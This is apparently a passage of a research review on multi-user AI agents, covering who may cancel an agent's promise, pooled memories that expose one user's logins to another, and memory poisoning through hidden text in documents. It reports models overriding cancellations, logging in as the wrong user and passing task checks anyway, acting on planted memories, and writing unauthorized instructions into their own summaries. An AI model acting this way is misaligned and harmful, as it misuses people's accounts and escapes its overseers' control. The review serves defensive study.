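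Tang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that unanchored promises, those made without the necessary tool call, persist even in frontier models. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduler, only 1.2% of its promises were unanchored, and the margin of error includes zero. The model often asked a question before acting, which is sensible when a user asks for a reminder "tomorrow morning" without giving a time.

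A promise can count as anchored and still fail, because the study checked only whether the agent had called a suitable tool, not what it had entered. A reminder set for the wrong day would pass, and so would holds on the same projector for both Maya and Tom if the reservation tool accepted them. For Ruth's shop, the check on each reply would need to confirm that the tool had accepted a hold on the promised projector for the right customer.

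## Who can cancel a promise made in a shared channel

Suppose Ruth's agent has recorded the hold on the projector, and the next morning one of Maya's colleagues writes in a shared Slack channel, "Don't bother holding that projector for Maya." The reservation tool keeps the agent from promising the projector twice, but it doesn't determine whether this colleague can give up Maya's claim. Such messages will probably become more common as teams share agents. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes Slack Code, a product that puts coding agents in channels where a whole team can steer their work.

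*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how six models handle messages that cancel a promise. Some models dropped promises at almost anyone's request. Others accepted a cancellation from the right person and then carried out the promise anyway.

### Standing over a promise

Wei and colleagues use the word standing for the authority to cancel a promise. The creditor, to whom the agent made the promise, always has it. So does anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone whom the operator (whoever runs the agent) authorizes in a policy. For a commitment $c$ owed to creditor $y$, let $D_c$ be the delegates $y$ has chosen for it and $P_c$ the people the policy authorizes. The set of people with standing is then

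$$S_c = \{y\} \cup D_c \cup P_c.$$

Standing to cancel a promise does not depend on rank. Alice's manager has no standing over a promise made to Alice unless Alice or the policy grants it. If Alice has said that Bob, a junior colleague, can decide, he has standing, but her permission covers only that promise.

The idea comes from the philosophy of promising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that a promise gives its recipient "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promiser does in one specific matter. If Alice has the authority to insist on a booking, she can also waive it, but Bob can't because he never had that authority. The definition is useful even to someone who doubts that software can have obligations, because Alice is relying on the booking either way.

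If Bob says, "Alice told me she doesn't need it," he is giving evidence of what Alice decided, and the agent should ask her. If he says the room is closed on Friday, he needs no authority to report that, but the agent should check it. If Alice has cancelled and Bob then says to go ahead, her cancellation still holds.

### From promise to booking

In the paper's example, Alice asks the team's assistant to book a meeting room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final. The researchers supply the assistant's promise, so every model starts from the same words. After some unrelated chat, Bob tells the assistant not to book the room.

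GPT-6.1 Sol's instructions allow only the requester or a named delegate to cancel, so it sends Alice a direct message. A scripted reply confirms that she still needs the room. Sol tells Bob, then goes back to answering colleagues' questions. Later, after an automated notice that the agenda is final, Sol checks that Maple is free and books it.

Without the policy, models failed in two ways. In one run, the model dropped the promise because Bob told it to. In another, Alice herself cancelled and the model replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," but it booked Maple when the notice arrived a few turns later.

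An agent makes an unauthorized release when it drops a promise on the word of someone without standing and does not ask the creditor. It makes an override when it carries out a promise after someone with standing has cancelled it. The researchers measured both because an agent could avoid unauthorized releases by never dropping a promise, or avoid overrides by dropping every promise, without paying attention to who was speaking.

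### How six models responded

The study used 15 scripted situations that varied who spoke (the creditor, a delegate, a peer, a manager or a bot) and what they said. Combining these with two policies, two delays, eight kinds of task and three sets of wording gave 1,440 episodes. One policy stated who may cancel a promise, and the other did not. The delay before the final notice included either one or twenty steps of unrelated activity. Two kinds of task were used to tune the prompts, and the results come from the 1,080 episodes that used the other six.

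The table gives results under the silent policy as percentages of the relevant runs. The last column covers episodes in which the creditor cancelled and a peer then said to go ahead.

| Model | Dropped, though nobody cancelled | Override | Unauthorized release | Obeyed "go ahead after all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 67 | 18 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 53 | 19 | 100 |
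| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 | 58 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often carried out cancelled promises. Qwen3.8-27B and Sol rarely did, but they dropped the promise after a peer's direct cancellation in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. Sol's overall rate of unauthorized release is lower because it usually asked the creditor when a peer only hinted at cancelling or when the message came from a bot. But it dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from the creditor's manager, compared with 22% after a peer's hint.

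Some of these drops are forgetting. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone without standing had, so it seems mostly to have forgotten them. A flaw in the test also inflates the baseline. One task asked the agent to post an announcement but did not supply the text, and several models reasonably requested it but never received it. All of Sol's baseline drops came from this task. A longer delay raised Qwen3.8-27B's baseline drop rate from 22% to 39% but lowered Luna's from 44% to 28%.

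Wei and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two Qwen models to size. That is plausible, but the models also come from different releases and ran at different numerical precision. Comparing each model with itself gives better evidence that keeping track of a conversation does not make a model better at judging whom to obey. When the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning, Gemma's override rate fell from 53% to 9%, but its rate of unauthorized releases, after subtracting baseline drops, rose from 11% to 46%. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

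Five of the six models usually obeyed the bystander who revived a cancelled request. Many acted immediately, without waiting for the condition the creditor had set, so one message from a bystander could undo both the cancellation and the condition. In the test, Bob asks the agent to go ahead with Alice's request. He may be entitled to ask for a room of his own, but the agent should treat that as a new promise to him.

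Stating the policy mainly helped the models that had dropped promises too readily. Unauthorized releases fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for Sol, even though the figures with the policy also count managers' cancellations. Override rose from 21% to 49% for Luna and stayed high for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, which also still obeyed the bystander about nine times in ten. The policy covers who may cancel a request but does not directly address who may revive one, so an operator might get better results by adding that rule.

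### A rule for one error, a status for the other

To find out what the models were missing, the researchers kept the silent policy and added information from the script. The table shows the effect on two models that made both errors.

| Information added | Gemma: override | Gemma: unauthorized release | Luna: override | Luna: unauthorized release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 19% | 21% | 58% |
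| A general rule about who can release a promise | 46% | 13% | 33% | 55% |
| The promise and its creditor | 74% | 3% | 37% | 19% |
| The promise, its creditor and its current status | 32% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

The rule had a larger effect on the models most inclined to defer. It cut unauthorized releases from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for Sol. Naming the creditor reduced these releases further, but it made Gemma, Luna and Llama more likely to carry out cancelled promises. This may be partly because the record still listed an "open commitment" after Alice had cancelled, so the models were acting on an entry that was false as well as incomplete.

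Adding the current status reduced override in every model with a substantial problem except Llama. None of the other information the researchers added reduced it. These results are a best case because the researchers' software already had information on which cancellations were valid.

### Letting the agent keep the record

A working agent has no script to consult, so the researchers gave five of the models a ledger to maintain themselves. One tool recorded each new promise and who it was owed to. Another changed a promise's status to open, released, done or on hold, and noted who had caused the change. The software showed the model the ledger after every message. Sol did not take part because it had no override to fix.

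Without a stated policy, the ledger reduced override from 67% to 6% in Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% in Gemma and from 21% to 0% in Luna. Llama recorded valid cancellations accurately but often did not act on them. All five models also recorded invalid cancellations as releases, in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, and then acted on those entries. After subtracting baseline drops, Gemma's unauthorized releases rose from 11% to 55%.

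The added policy gave the models a rule for what to record. The table shows strict accuracy, which requires a model to take the right action and, in some situations, to tell the creditor what happened.

| Model | Policy alone | Policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 83% |

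Only Luna's gain is clearly larger than the margin of error. The gain is large and brings Luna level with Sol, which scored 81% with the policy alone.

The ledger is still only text that the model writes and may misread. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared several ways of tracking a project's steps when the user cancelled some of them. Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning, completed 38% of ten-step projects without error from the transcript alone, 55% with an accurate checklist and 70% with a ledger it kept itself. It completed 98% when software refused any step that was cancelled, already done or not yet allowed. But in a test with reworded requests, success with this software fell from 100% to 78%, because the software relied on a model to work out which step each request meant.

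The software also needs to check that an approval still holds at the moment of action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents did when an approval was withdrawn after they had read it but before they acted. A timely notice of the withdrawal stopped nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models tested, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. Ruth's reservation tool could therefore check the status of Maya's hold before every sale, and accept a release only from the verified account of Maya or someone else with standing.

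### When a manager steps in

Managers often have good reason to overrule their staff. Alice's manager, Carol, may control the budget or need the room for a client, and she would not expect an assistant to ask Alice's permission. Under the definition of standing, the operator's policy can give managers the power to cancel. When the policy does not cover this, Wei and colleagues consider the right answer unclear, so they leave managers' direct and hinted cancellations out of the error rates. Their results do not show that obeying a manager is generally a mistake.

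Other researchers use rank to decide whose instruction prevails. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models let a chief executive's order override an engineer's conflicting request. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses software outside the model to give priority to users with more authority. Under a strict ranking, Carol could cancel Alice's booking, but Bob could not, even if Alice had put him in charge of it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call their benchmark's fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation" and favor explicit policies that people can audit and contest.

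Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent treats stopping an action and releasing a promise separately. Carol may be entitled to stop the booking, but Alice has not given up her claim and will still expect a room on Friday. The agent could obey Carol and immediately tell Alice that it will not book the room, and why. Wei and colleagues did not test this. Their policy requires the agent to notify Alice when a delegate cancels, but gives managers no authority by default.

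Giving managers broad authority also makes their accounts more valuable to an impostor. When it had no policy, Sol dropped the promise after every direct cancellation from a manager, and it never checked a manager's second-hand report with the creditor. An operator who wants managers to overrule staff could limit that power to particular tasks, such as purchases from the manager's own budget.

### A cancellation in another session

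Every episode took place in one scripted channel, and the cancellation came in the same conversation as the promise. The study therefore measures lost state and unclear authority within a single session. Most runs had reasoning turned off, and only the creditor answered the agent's questions.

Extending the results to separate sessions is an inference. Suppose Alice cancels the booking in a direct message, and the notice about the agenda arrives in the team's channel. If the direct message and the channel have separate histories, the channel session contains the promise but not the cancellation, so even a model that never overrides a cancellation it has seen would book the room. A ledger shared by both sessions would fix this if the agent updated it correctly.

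The closest evidence on that condition concerns permissions rather than promises. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had models maintain a memory of who could do what over several sessions, updating it each time from only the previous memory and the latest session. A second model then received a request and the finished memory, but not the history. When the memory used structured records, the second model carried out 27.7% of unauthorized requests on average, compared with 0.8% when the first model had written the memory all at once from the full history.

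Some errors resemble the false entries in the promise ledgers, because the models recorded an unauthorized person's remark as a change in permissions. In others, the models failed to save a valid change, so a revoked permission stayed active. When the memory wrongly showed a permission, the second model acted on it in 99% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the model acted on the permission in only 1 of 390 trials. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three sessions reduced unauthorized actions to 4.3%, but this requires the owner to keep the original conversations.

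## One user's login used on behalf of another

An owner could give every session the same memory so that refusals, promises and cancellations don't get lost between channels. Some new products do this for whole teams. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, describes a beta version that gives a team's agents the same chat history, code and documents, and warns that a wrong fact then affects the whole team. Shared memory may also contain logins. If an agent saves Alice's airline password while helping her and retrieves it while helping Bob, it may change Alice's flight instead of Bob's.

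An agent that does this is a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy for a program that holds authority from one person and uses it for another. The mistake doesn't require an attacker. Alice gave the agent a valid password for a good reason, Bob is honest about who he is, and the airline receives a correct login. Checking Bob's identity would not prevent the mistake, because he would pass.

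*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often agents with pooled memory use one user's login on behalf of another. The agents constantly retrieved other people's passwords but rarely used them, except when the memory returned a single wrong password as the user's own.

### From retrieval to harm

The study used AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 users have accounts on versions of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. Each task begins with the requester's name, email address and phone number. The agent then writes code that logs in to the apps and does the work. The users' histories contained 763 distinct successful logins, and the researchers saved each one as a note in a single store.

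They tracked three events. In exposure ($E$), another user's credential, meaning a username and password, reaches the agent's context. In misuse ($B$), the agent makes at least one request to an app while logged in as that other user, the victim. In a state change ($S$), the victim's account is different at the end of the run. The rate of harm is then

$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B].$$

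The first factor depends on the store and the search, the second on the model and the wording of the memory, and the third on the task and the wording.

Multiplying the rates gives the exact answer only under two assumptions. First, the agent can log in as someone else only with a credential from its context, so misuse requires exposure. Second, the victim's account can change only through a session logged in as the victim, so a state change requires misuse. Both assumptions held in AppWorld. Agents without memory never acted in another person's account in 500 runs, and no victim's account changed in 675 audited runs without another user's credential. The second assumption would fail for a shared calendar, for example, where Bob can alter Alice's entries from his own account, and the formula would then undercount the harm.

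In one test, the researchers put a wrong credential into every context, so $\Pr[E] = 1$. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the victim's account in 10 of those. The harm rate was therefore $1 \times 31/35 \times 10/31$, or about 29%.

### Common exposure and rare misuse

When the search returned the five notes that best matched a task, they included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. This happened for at least one app in 99.5% of tasks. The researchers tried 54 combinations of note wording, search method and number of notes, and the share of apps affected ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate store for each user eliminated the exposure.

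Agents seldom used another user's login after retrieving it. DeepSeek did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs with the second kind of note. A test that counted only exposure would have classified nearly all of these runs as harmful.

DeepSeek unexpectedly misused logins more often when it was given fewer notes. When the researchers reworded the retrieved notes as the user's own saved logins, DeepSeek misused a login in 8 of 60 runs with five notes, but in 34 to 36 of 60 with only the best match. Seeing several different usernames probably makes it clearer that the logins cannot all belong to one person. An owner who shortens the list of retrieved memories to save money could therefore make this mistake more likely.

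### One wrong password in an accurate memory

For the stress test, the researchers gave the agent a memory containing the requester's own credentials for two to six apps, then replaced one of them with another user's valid credential. In the most dangerous version, they put the list under a heading that labeled it as credentials from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use to log in directly. The agent's only warning was a username that did not match the requester.

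The table shows how many of 35 runs involved another user's login under five wordings of the same memory. The "record" versions use the heading and list each login as a line of data. The "narrative" versions describe an earlier session in a sentence and contain no instruction to use the login.

| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner at end of line | The same, with a caution | Narrative, no owner | Narrative, owner named |
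|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

With an unlabeled record, the seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the victim's account in 4 to 15 of the 35 runs, depending on the model. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents do this in practice. The heading is written in the user's voice, so an agent that logs in with the wrong password is arguably following instructions. When the researchers left the user's own credential in the memory beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet.

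### Naming the owner

The study's main comparison is between the two narrative versions, which are identical except for the name. One reads "Earlier session: logged into Gmail" and the other "Earlier session for Norman Smith: logged into Gmail", each followed by the username and password. With the name added, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, a total that includes the runs in the table and 60 more from an earlier set of tasks.

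The starting figure of 92 cases is a much lower rate than the 80% to 94% in the record version because narrative notes are less dangerous even without a name. Sol, Luna and Grok hardly ever misused these notes, so 91 of the 92 cases come from the other four models. The effect is large for those four, and it appeared again when the test was repeated with DeepSeek and Sonnet.

The name seems to work by letting the agent compare the login's owner with the person it is serving. When the researchers removed the requester's details from the start of the task, agents misused notes that named the owner in 9 of 95 runs, compared with 1 of 390 when the details were present. Names also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents were not just matching names to usernames. In that test, DeepSeek and Sonnet each used unnamed logins in 17 of 35 runs and named ones in none. Naming only the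 wrong login's owner worked as well as naming every owner.

A name at the end of the line was much less reliable. In one run, a requester named Denise asked Sonnet to star her email threads with coworkers. Sonnet used a Gmail login that ended with a tag naming Norman Smith as its owner, and edited 54 of his threads. Moving the owner to the start of the line reduced misuse from 23 runs to 4 for DeepSeek and from 28 to 3 for Sonnet, although this also changed the syntax. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own credentials reduced misuse less, to 13 runs for DeepSeek and 25 for Sonnet.

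Naming owners had a small drawback. When the memory was accurate, agents given narrative notes that named owners completed 3 to 5 fewer of 35 tasks than agents with no memory. They also looked up passwords more often than agents given records, but so did agents given narrative notes without names. Agents given a record that began with the owner's name used their stored passwords about as often as agents given an ordinary record.

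The protection depends on the name being right. When the researchers labeled the victim's login with the requester's name in narrative form, DeepSeek and Sonnet used it in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. When the false name was at the start of a record, they used it in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as with no label. The agent relies on the label, so a wrong name removes the only clue to the owner besides the username. The software should therefore take the owner's name from the verified session in which it saved the login. Guessing the owner later is less reliable. A model with a list of all 99 users could identify the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but of none that had a phone number as the username.

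Even a correct label doesn't show what the requester is allowed to do. The researchers added a sentence in which the requester claimed authority to manage the named owner's account. DeepSeek then acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8 of 10, while neither did so in any run without the claim. Here the label helped the agent find the account that the unverified claim referred to.

### Tests that passed in the wrong account

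Twenty-nine runs by DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 passed AppWorld's own checks for task completion while using another user's login. Detailed records remain for 28 of those runs, and in 19 of them the victim's account had changed.

In one run, Andrew Brown asked for a pair of gift-wrapped earbuds. DeepSeek logged in to Amazon as Katie Simpson, charged $230 to her saved card and sent the earbuds to her saved address. The run passed all nine tests because they accepted an order placed in another user's account. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have counted it as a good result.

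Auditing the victim's account catches such purchases but misses most of the Gmail cases, in which the agent only read the victim's mail and changed nothing. To catch both, So and colleagues recorded which user's login each request carried. The agents themselves rarely checked whose account they were using. In the earlier set of tasks, after logging in as someone else, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

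All these results come from one simulated environment, mostly with notes written from templates. The researchers also chose their main comparison after collecting the main data, though they fixed the second set of tasks and wordings before running it.

### Habits that spread without a password

Pooled memory would be unsafe to share even with the passwords removed. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one user's harmless working habits carry over to another user. Suppose Alice asks a hospital's agent how many patients the hospital saw last year and explains that she means the past 12 months. Bob later asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent applies Alice's definition and gives Bob the wrong number.

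The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, including definitions, rounding rules and ways of counting. They paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, had completed correctly without it. One set-up was an agent that writes code to query hospital databases and reuses earlier solutions. The other was a simulated Slack workspace in which all users shared one history, as happens on a small scale when OpenClaw puts different people's direct messages in one session. The earlier user's convention caused errors in 57% of the later runs in Slack, and in 60% and 71% on the two hospital databases. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors in the later tasks, so everyday rates are presumably lower.

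Users would often have no way to notice a failure. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. On the other, which has a more complex structure, the borrowed code often broke, and 41% of the failures produced no answer.

To prevent this, the researchers had a model rewrite each interaction before saving it, keeping the reusable content and removing personal conventions. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the databases, because the rewriting cleaned the text and not the stored code. For example, a rule that rounded costs to whole numbers could disappear from the description but remain in the program that the agent copied.

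Labeling each entry with its owner's name might help less here than it does with passwords. A password belongs entirely to Alice, but the agent would have to work out which part of her database query reflects her habits. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest recording each entry's user, task and scope, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code, but they did not test either idea.

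### Keeping the memory out of the context

Access control acts before memory entries reach the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The software can give each user a separate store, filter a shared store by owner during the search, or check the owner of each result before adding it to the context. MemLeak, an October 2026 study by Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, traces leaks between users to searches that return other people's entries from a pooled memory. In its experiments with synthetic users, any one of these measures could block the leak, according to Lin and colleagues.

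Lin and colleagues also state the requirement formally. Let $\text{scope}(m)$ be the set of people who may currently read memory $m$. In the notation from the first section, with $u_t$ as the verified requester, retrieval must satisfy

$$\rho(M_{t-1}, x_t, u_t) \subseteq \{\, m \in M_{t-1} : u_t \in \text{scope}(m) \,\}.$$

If Alice's password is scoped to her alone, the search cannot return it to Bob. Exposure is then zero, so the harm formula also gives zero, whatever the model would have done with the password. A label lowers the chance of misuse, by an amount that depends on the model and the wording, but does not change exposure. Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* reports a similar limit in work by Shub Argha. A warning that stored text came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, a large improvement that still left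 more than a third of the original contamination.

A labeled password also remains in the context, where the agent can mishandle it in other ways. In 3 of 105 runs where the notes named the password's owner, the agent first tried to log in with the requester's username and the other user's password. The login failed, but the agent had sent the password to the service.

According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the consumer assistants ChatGPT and Claude already tie each memory to a user's account, while Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them with filters. A separate store for each user is harder to breach by accident, but each one needs its own indexes and logs. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes both designs as workable at moderate numbers of users. The overhead of separate stores becomes a serious problem for a service with 400 million users, like the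 one the paper studies, but it doesn't justify shared storage for an agent that serves a team of twenty.

A filter that checks permissions during retrieval eliminated leaks between customers in one company's system with little overhead, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). But every route to the data needs such a filter. In *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), a system called AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users, and a later report found that one of its shared search functions lacked a filter.

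If the software saves Alice's password under Bob's name, both a filter and a separate store will give it to Bob. An agent's owner could cause this by mistakenly linking Bob's Slack account to Alice. Labels are still worth adding as a second layer because they may stop the agent if a filter fails, but a label copied from the same wrong record would fail too.

The app can provide another barrier. When So and colleagues repeated part of their study in a simulated shop, the agent had to authenticate customers before acting. The search returned another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent accessed another customer's data in only one task, the same number as without memory. With the delegated tokens described earlier, the agent would not need to keep Alice's password in its memory.

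### What separate memories lose

Strict separation brings back the problem that pooling was meant to solve, because Bob's agent has to rediscover a reliable way to file expenses even if Alice's has already found one. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* reports that ShareMem, the design that pools lessons but keeps preferences separate, did better than memory limited to one user, especially when that user had no relevant experience. Larger pools and wider access to other people's preferences did not necessarily improve results, so much of the benefit may be available without sharing everything.

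Filtering a pool of notes after retrieval can leave very little. So and colleagues had a model discard every retrieved note that did not seem to belong to the requester. With a single retrieved note, misuse fell from 35 of 60 runs to none. However, the filter left the memory empty in 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks, depending on the kind and number of notes. This is the right result for passwords, because Bob had no use for anyone else's, but it would remove most of what made the pool useful if the notes were advice about filing expenses.

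*AIM* (2026) proposes marking each memory public or private within one shared store. Everyone can read a public memory, but only the user who created it can change or delete it. The design depends on correct marking, since everyone could read a password marked public by mistake. It also does not prevent the errors in *No Attacker Needed*, because even if Bob is allowed to read Alice's database query, her definition of "last year" may be wrong for him.

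Summaries and calculations are harder to classify. Suppose the agent works out a department's average pay from restricted salary records and saves only the average. The average may look safe to share because it doesn't show anyone's salary, even though the records behind it were restricted. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) simulated a shared memory that checks what each stored result came from before releasing it. This eliminated leaks that checks on the content alone had missed, but agents could reuse fewer stored results.

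## False memories planted in one session and used in another

Giving each user a separate memory keeps Alice's password away from Bob, but text from strangers can still end up in Alice's memory. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarize a supplier's web page. An attacker has hidden text in the page that leads the agent to save a false note that Alice wants copies of her invoices sent to an outside address. Two weeks later, in a new session, she asks the agent to send an invoice. The memory search correctly returns the note because it is stored under her name, and the agent sends the attacker a copy of the invoice.

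This attack is called memory poisoning. The attacker doesn't need an account with the agent and doesn't have to impersonate anyone, so checking Alice's identity doesn't stop the attack. Ordinary prompt injection has to work in the session where the agent reads the hostile text, but a poisoned memory can take effect after Alice has closed that session and forgotten the page.

### Reading, storing, retrieving and acting

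The attack has four stages. The agent reads hostile content during an ordinary task, the agent or its memory software stores some version of it, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Once the agent has read the text, the chance of harm from one later request is

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] = \Pr[\text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}].$$

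*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study by Dash, Ge and colleagues (June 2026), describes four ways an attacker's text can enter an agent's memory. A document can contain an explicit instruction to remember something. It can also present a false claim as useful information, which the agent saves because it has standing instructions to keep anything relevant. Hostile text can survive compaction if the summarizer treats it as important. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, called a skill, and a step that the attacker slipped into the task becomes part of the skill. If the agent revises its skills as it uses them, each error-free run can make the extra step look better established.

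Stored text can mislead a later session even without an outside attacker. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's September disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorized instructions into their compaction summaries and sometimes followed them in later contexts.

### When a fresh session helps

In the notation of the first section, a later session receives $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$. If the update function $U$ stored nothing from the hostile page in the memory $M_{t-1}$, the agent gets the same context as if it had never opened the page, so starting a new session ends the attack. This is useful because hostile text can stay effective for a long time in an open conversation. In one test in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), false information left in the transcript still caused harm in 41% of runs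 when the relevant request was the twentieth.

If the agent did store the text, a new session gives the attack another chance. When the model Qwen3.5-Plus had saved hostile content but had not acted on it at the first opportunity, Li and colleagues sent one more ordinary request in a new session. The share of stored attacks that had succeeded rose from 41% to 86% for instructions planted in memory, and from 61% to 94% for false facts. For instructions planted in skills, it rose only from 27% to 29%.

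Stored text also does not necessarily lose its effect with repeated use. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) exposed an agent to hostile text once and then ran five fresh sessions on the same stored files. In 36 memory tests, GPT-5.4 saved the text three times and acted on it in all five later sessions each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it eight times and acted on it in six to eight tests in each later session. The follow-up request was identical in every session and always related to the planted text, so these rates are probably higher than they would be over a week of varied work.

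A planted task can run as a scheduled job, without a related request. The agent in this study, Nanobot, wakes every 30 minutes by default and carries out the tasks in a file that it can edit. Qwen3-235B added the attacker's task to that file in 28 of 30 tests, and each time it woke, it carried out the task in 21 to 23 of them.

Resetting can also save hostile text to memory, because OpenClaw's `/new` command copies the end of the old conversation into the daily notes. If Alice resets straight after the agent reads hostile text, that text could end up in the notes, so she would need to check them as well as reset.

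Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. If the agent acts on a planted instruction, its record of that session can contain the instruction too, as part of its own work. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems they tested. In 18% to 40% of the later searches that returned hostile text, depending on the system, at least some of that text came from a newer or rewritten entry. Alice would therefore also have to remove the copies, any scheduled jobs and any altered files, and close sessions that still had the text in their history.

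### Six models behind commercial assistants

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct study of commercial assistants. It calls the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory lies dormant until a later request makes it relevant. The attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, but cannot see the memory store or the assistant's instructions and takes no part in the later conversation.

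The researchers paired news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner, and 200 were meant to change what an agent did with its tools. The researchers had language models search for one reusable attack wording that worked with many documents and many false memories.

A separate test measured whether models used false memories in later sessions, with 400 of the false memories stored among harmless ones. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory. Testing this stage separately gave every model the same number of memories. Otherwise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have had only 15 false memories of the kind aimed at an agent's actions.

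The table gives percentages for models that controlled their own memory. The columns for use cover only related requests in sessions where the false memory had reached the context.

| Model | Saved, preferences and beliefs | Saved, agent actions | Used, preferences and beliefs | Used, agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
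| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

Sonnet rarely saved a false memory about an agent's actions, but when the researchers put one in its store, it acted on the memory in 60% of sessions. It was cautious mostly about documents and trusted its own memory much more. An owner who relies on a careful model therefore needs to know what else can write to the store, such as a separate summarizer or a model that the agent used before an upgrade.

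When a model selected which memories were relevant, it returned the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Depending on the assistant's model, attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded end to end for 41% to 74% of related requests, and attacks on agent actions succeeded for 3% to 66%. For unrelated requests, the success rate was at most 5% for every model. This makes a false memory hard to notice, since Alice's agent could behave normally for weeks before she next asked it to send an invoice.

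The rates also depend on the software around the model. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, all six models' storage rates fell for both kinds of memory. Gemini's rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 89% to 54%. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in setups modeled on Anthropic's or Google's products. An earlier, simpler attack made the GPT models save only 3% to 4% of false memories about preferences and beliefs, so much of the danger to them came from the search for effective wording. The same attack worked on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek in 62% to 79% of cases.

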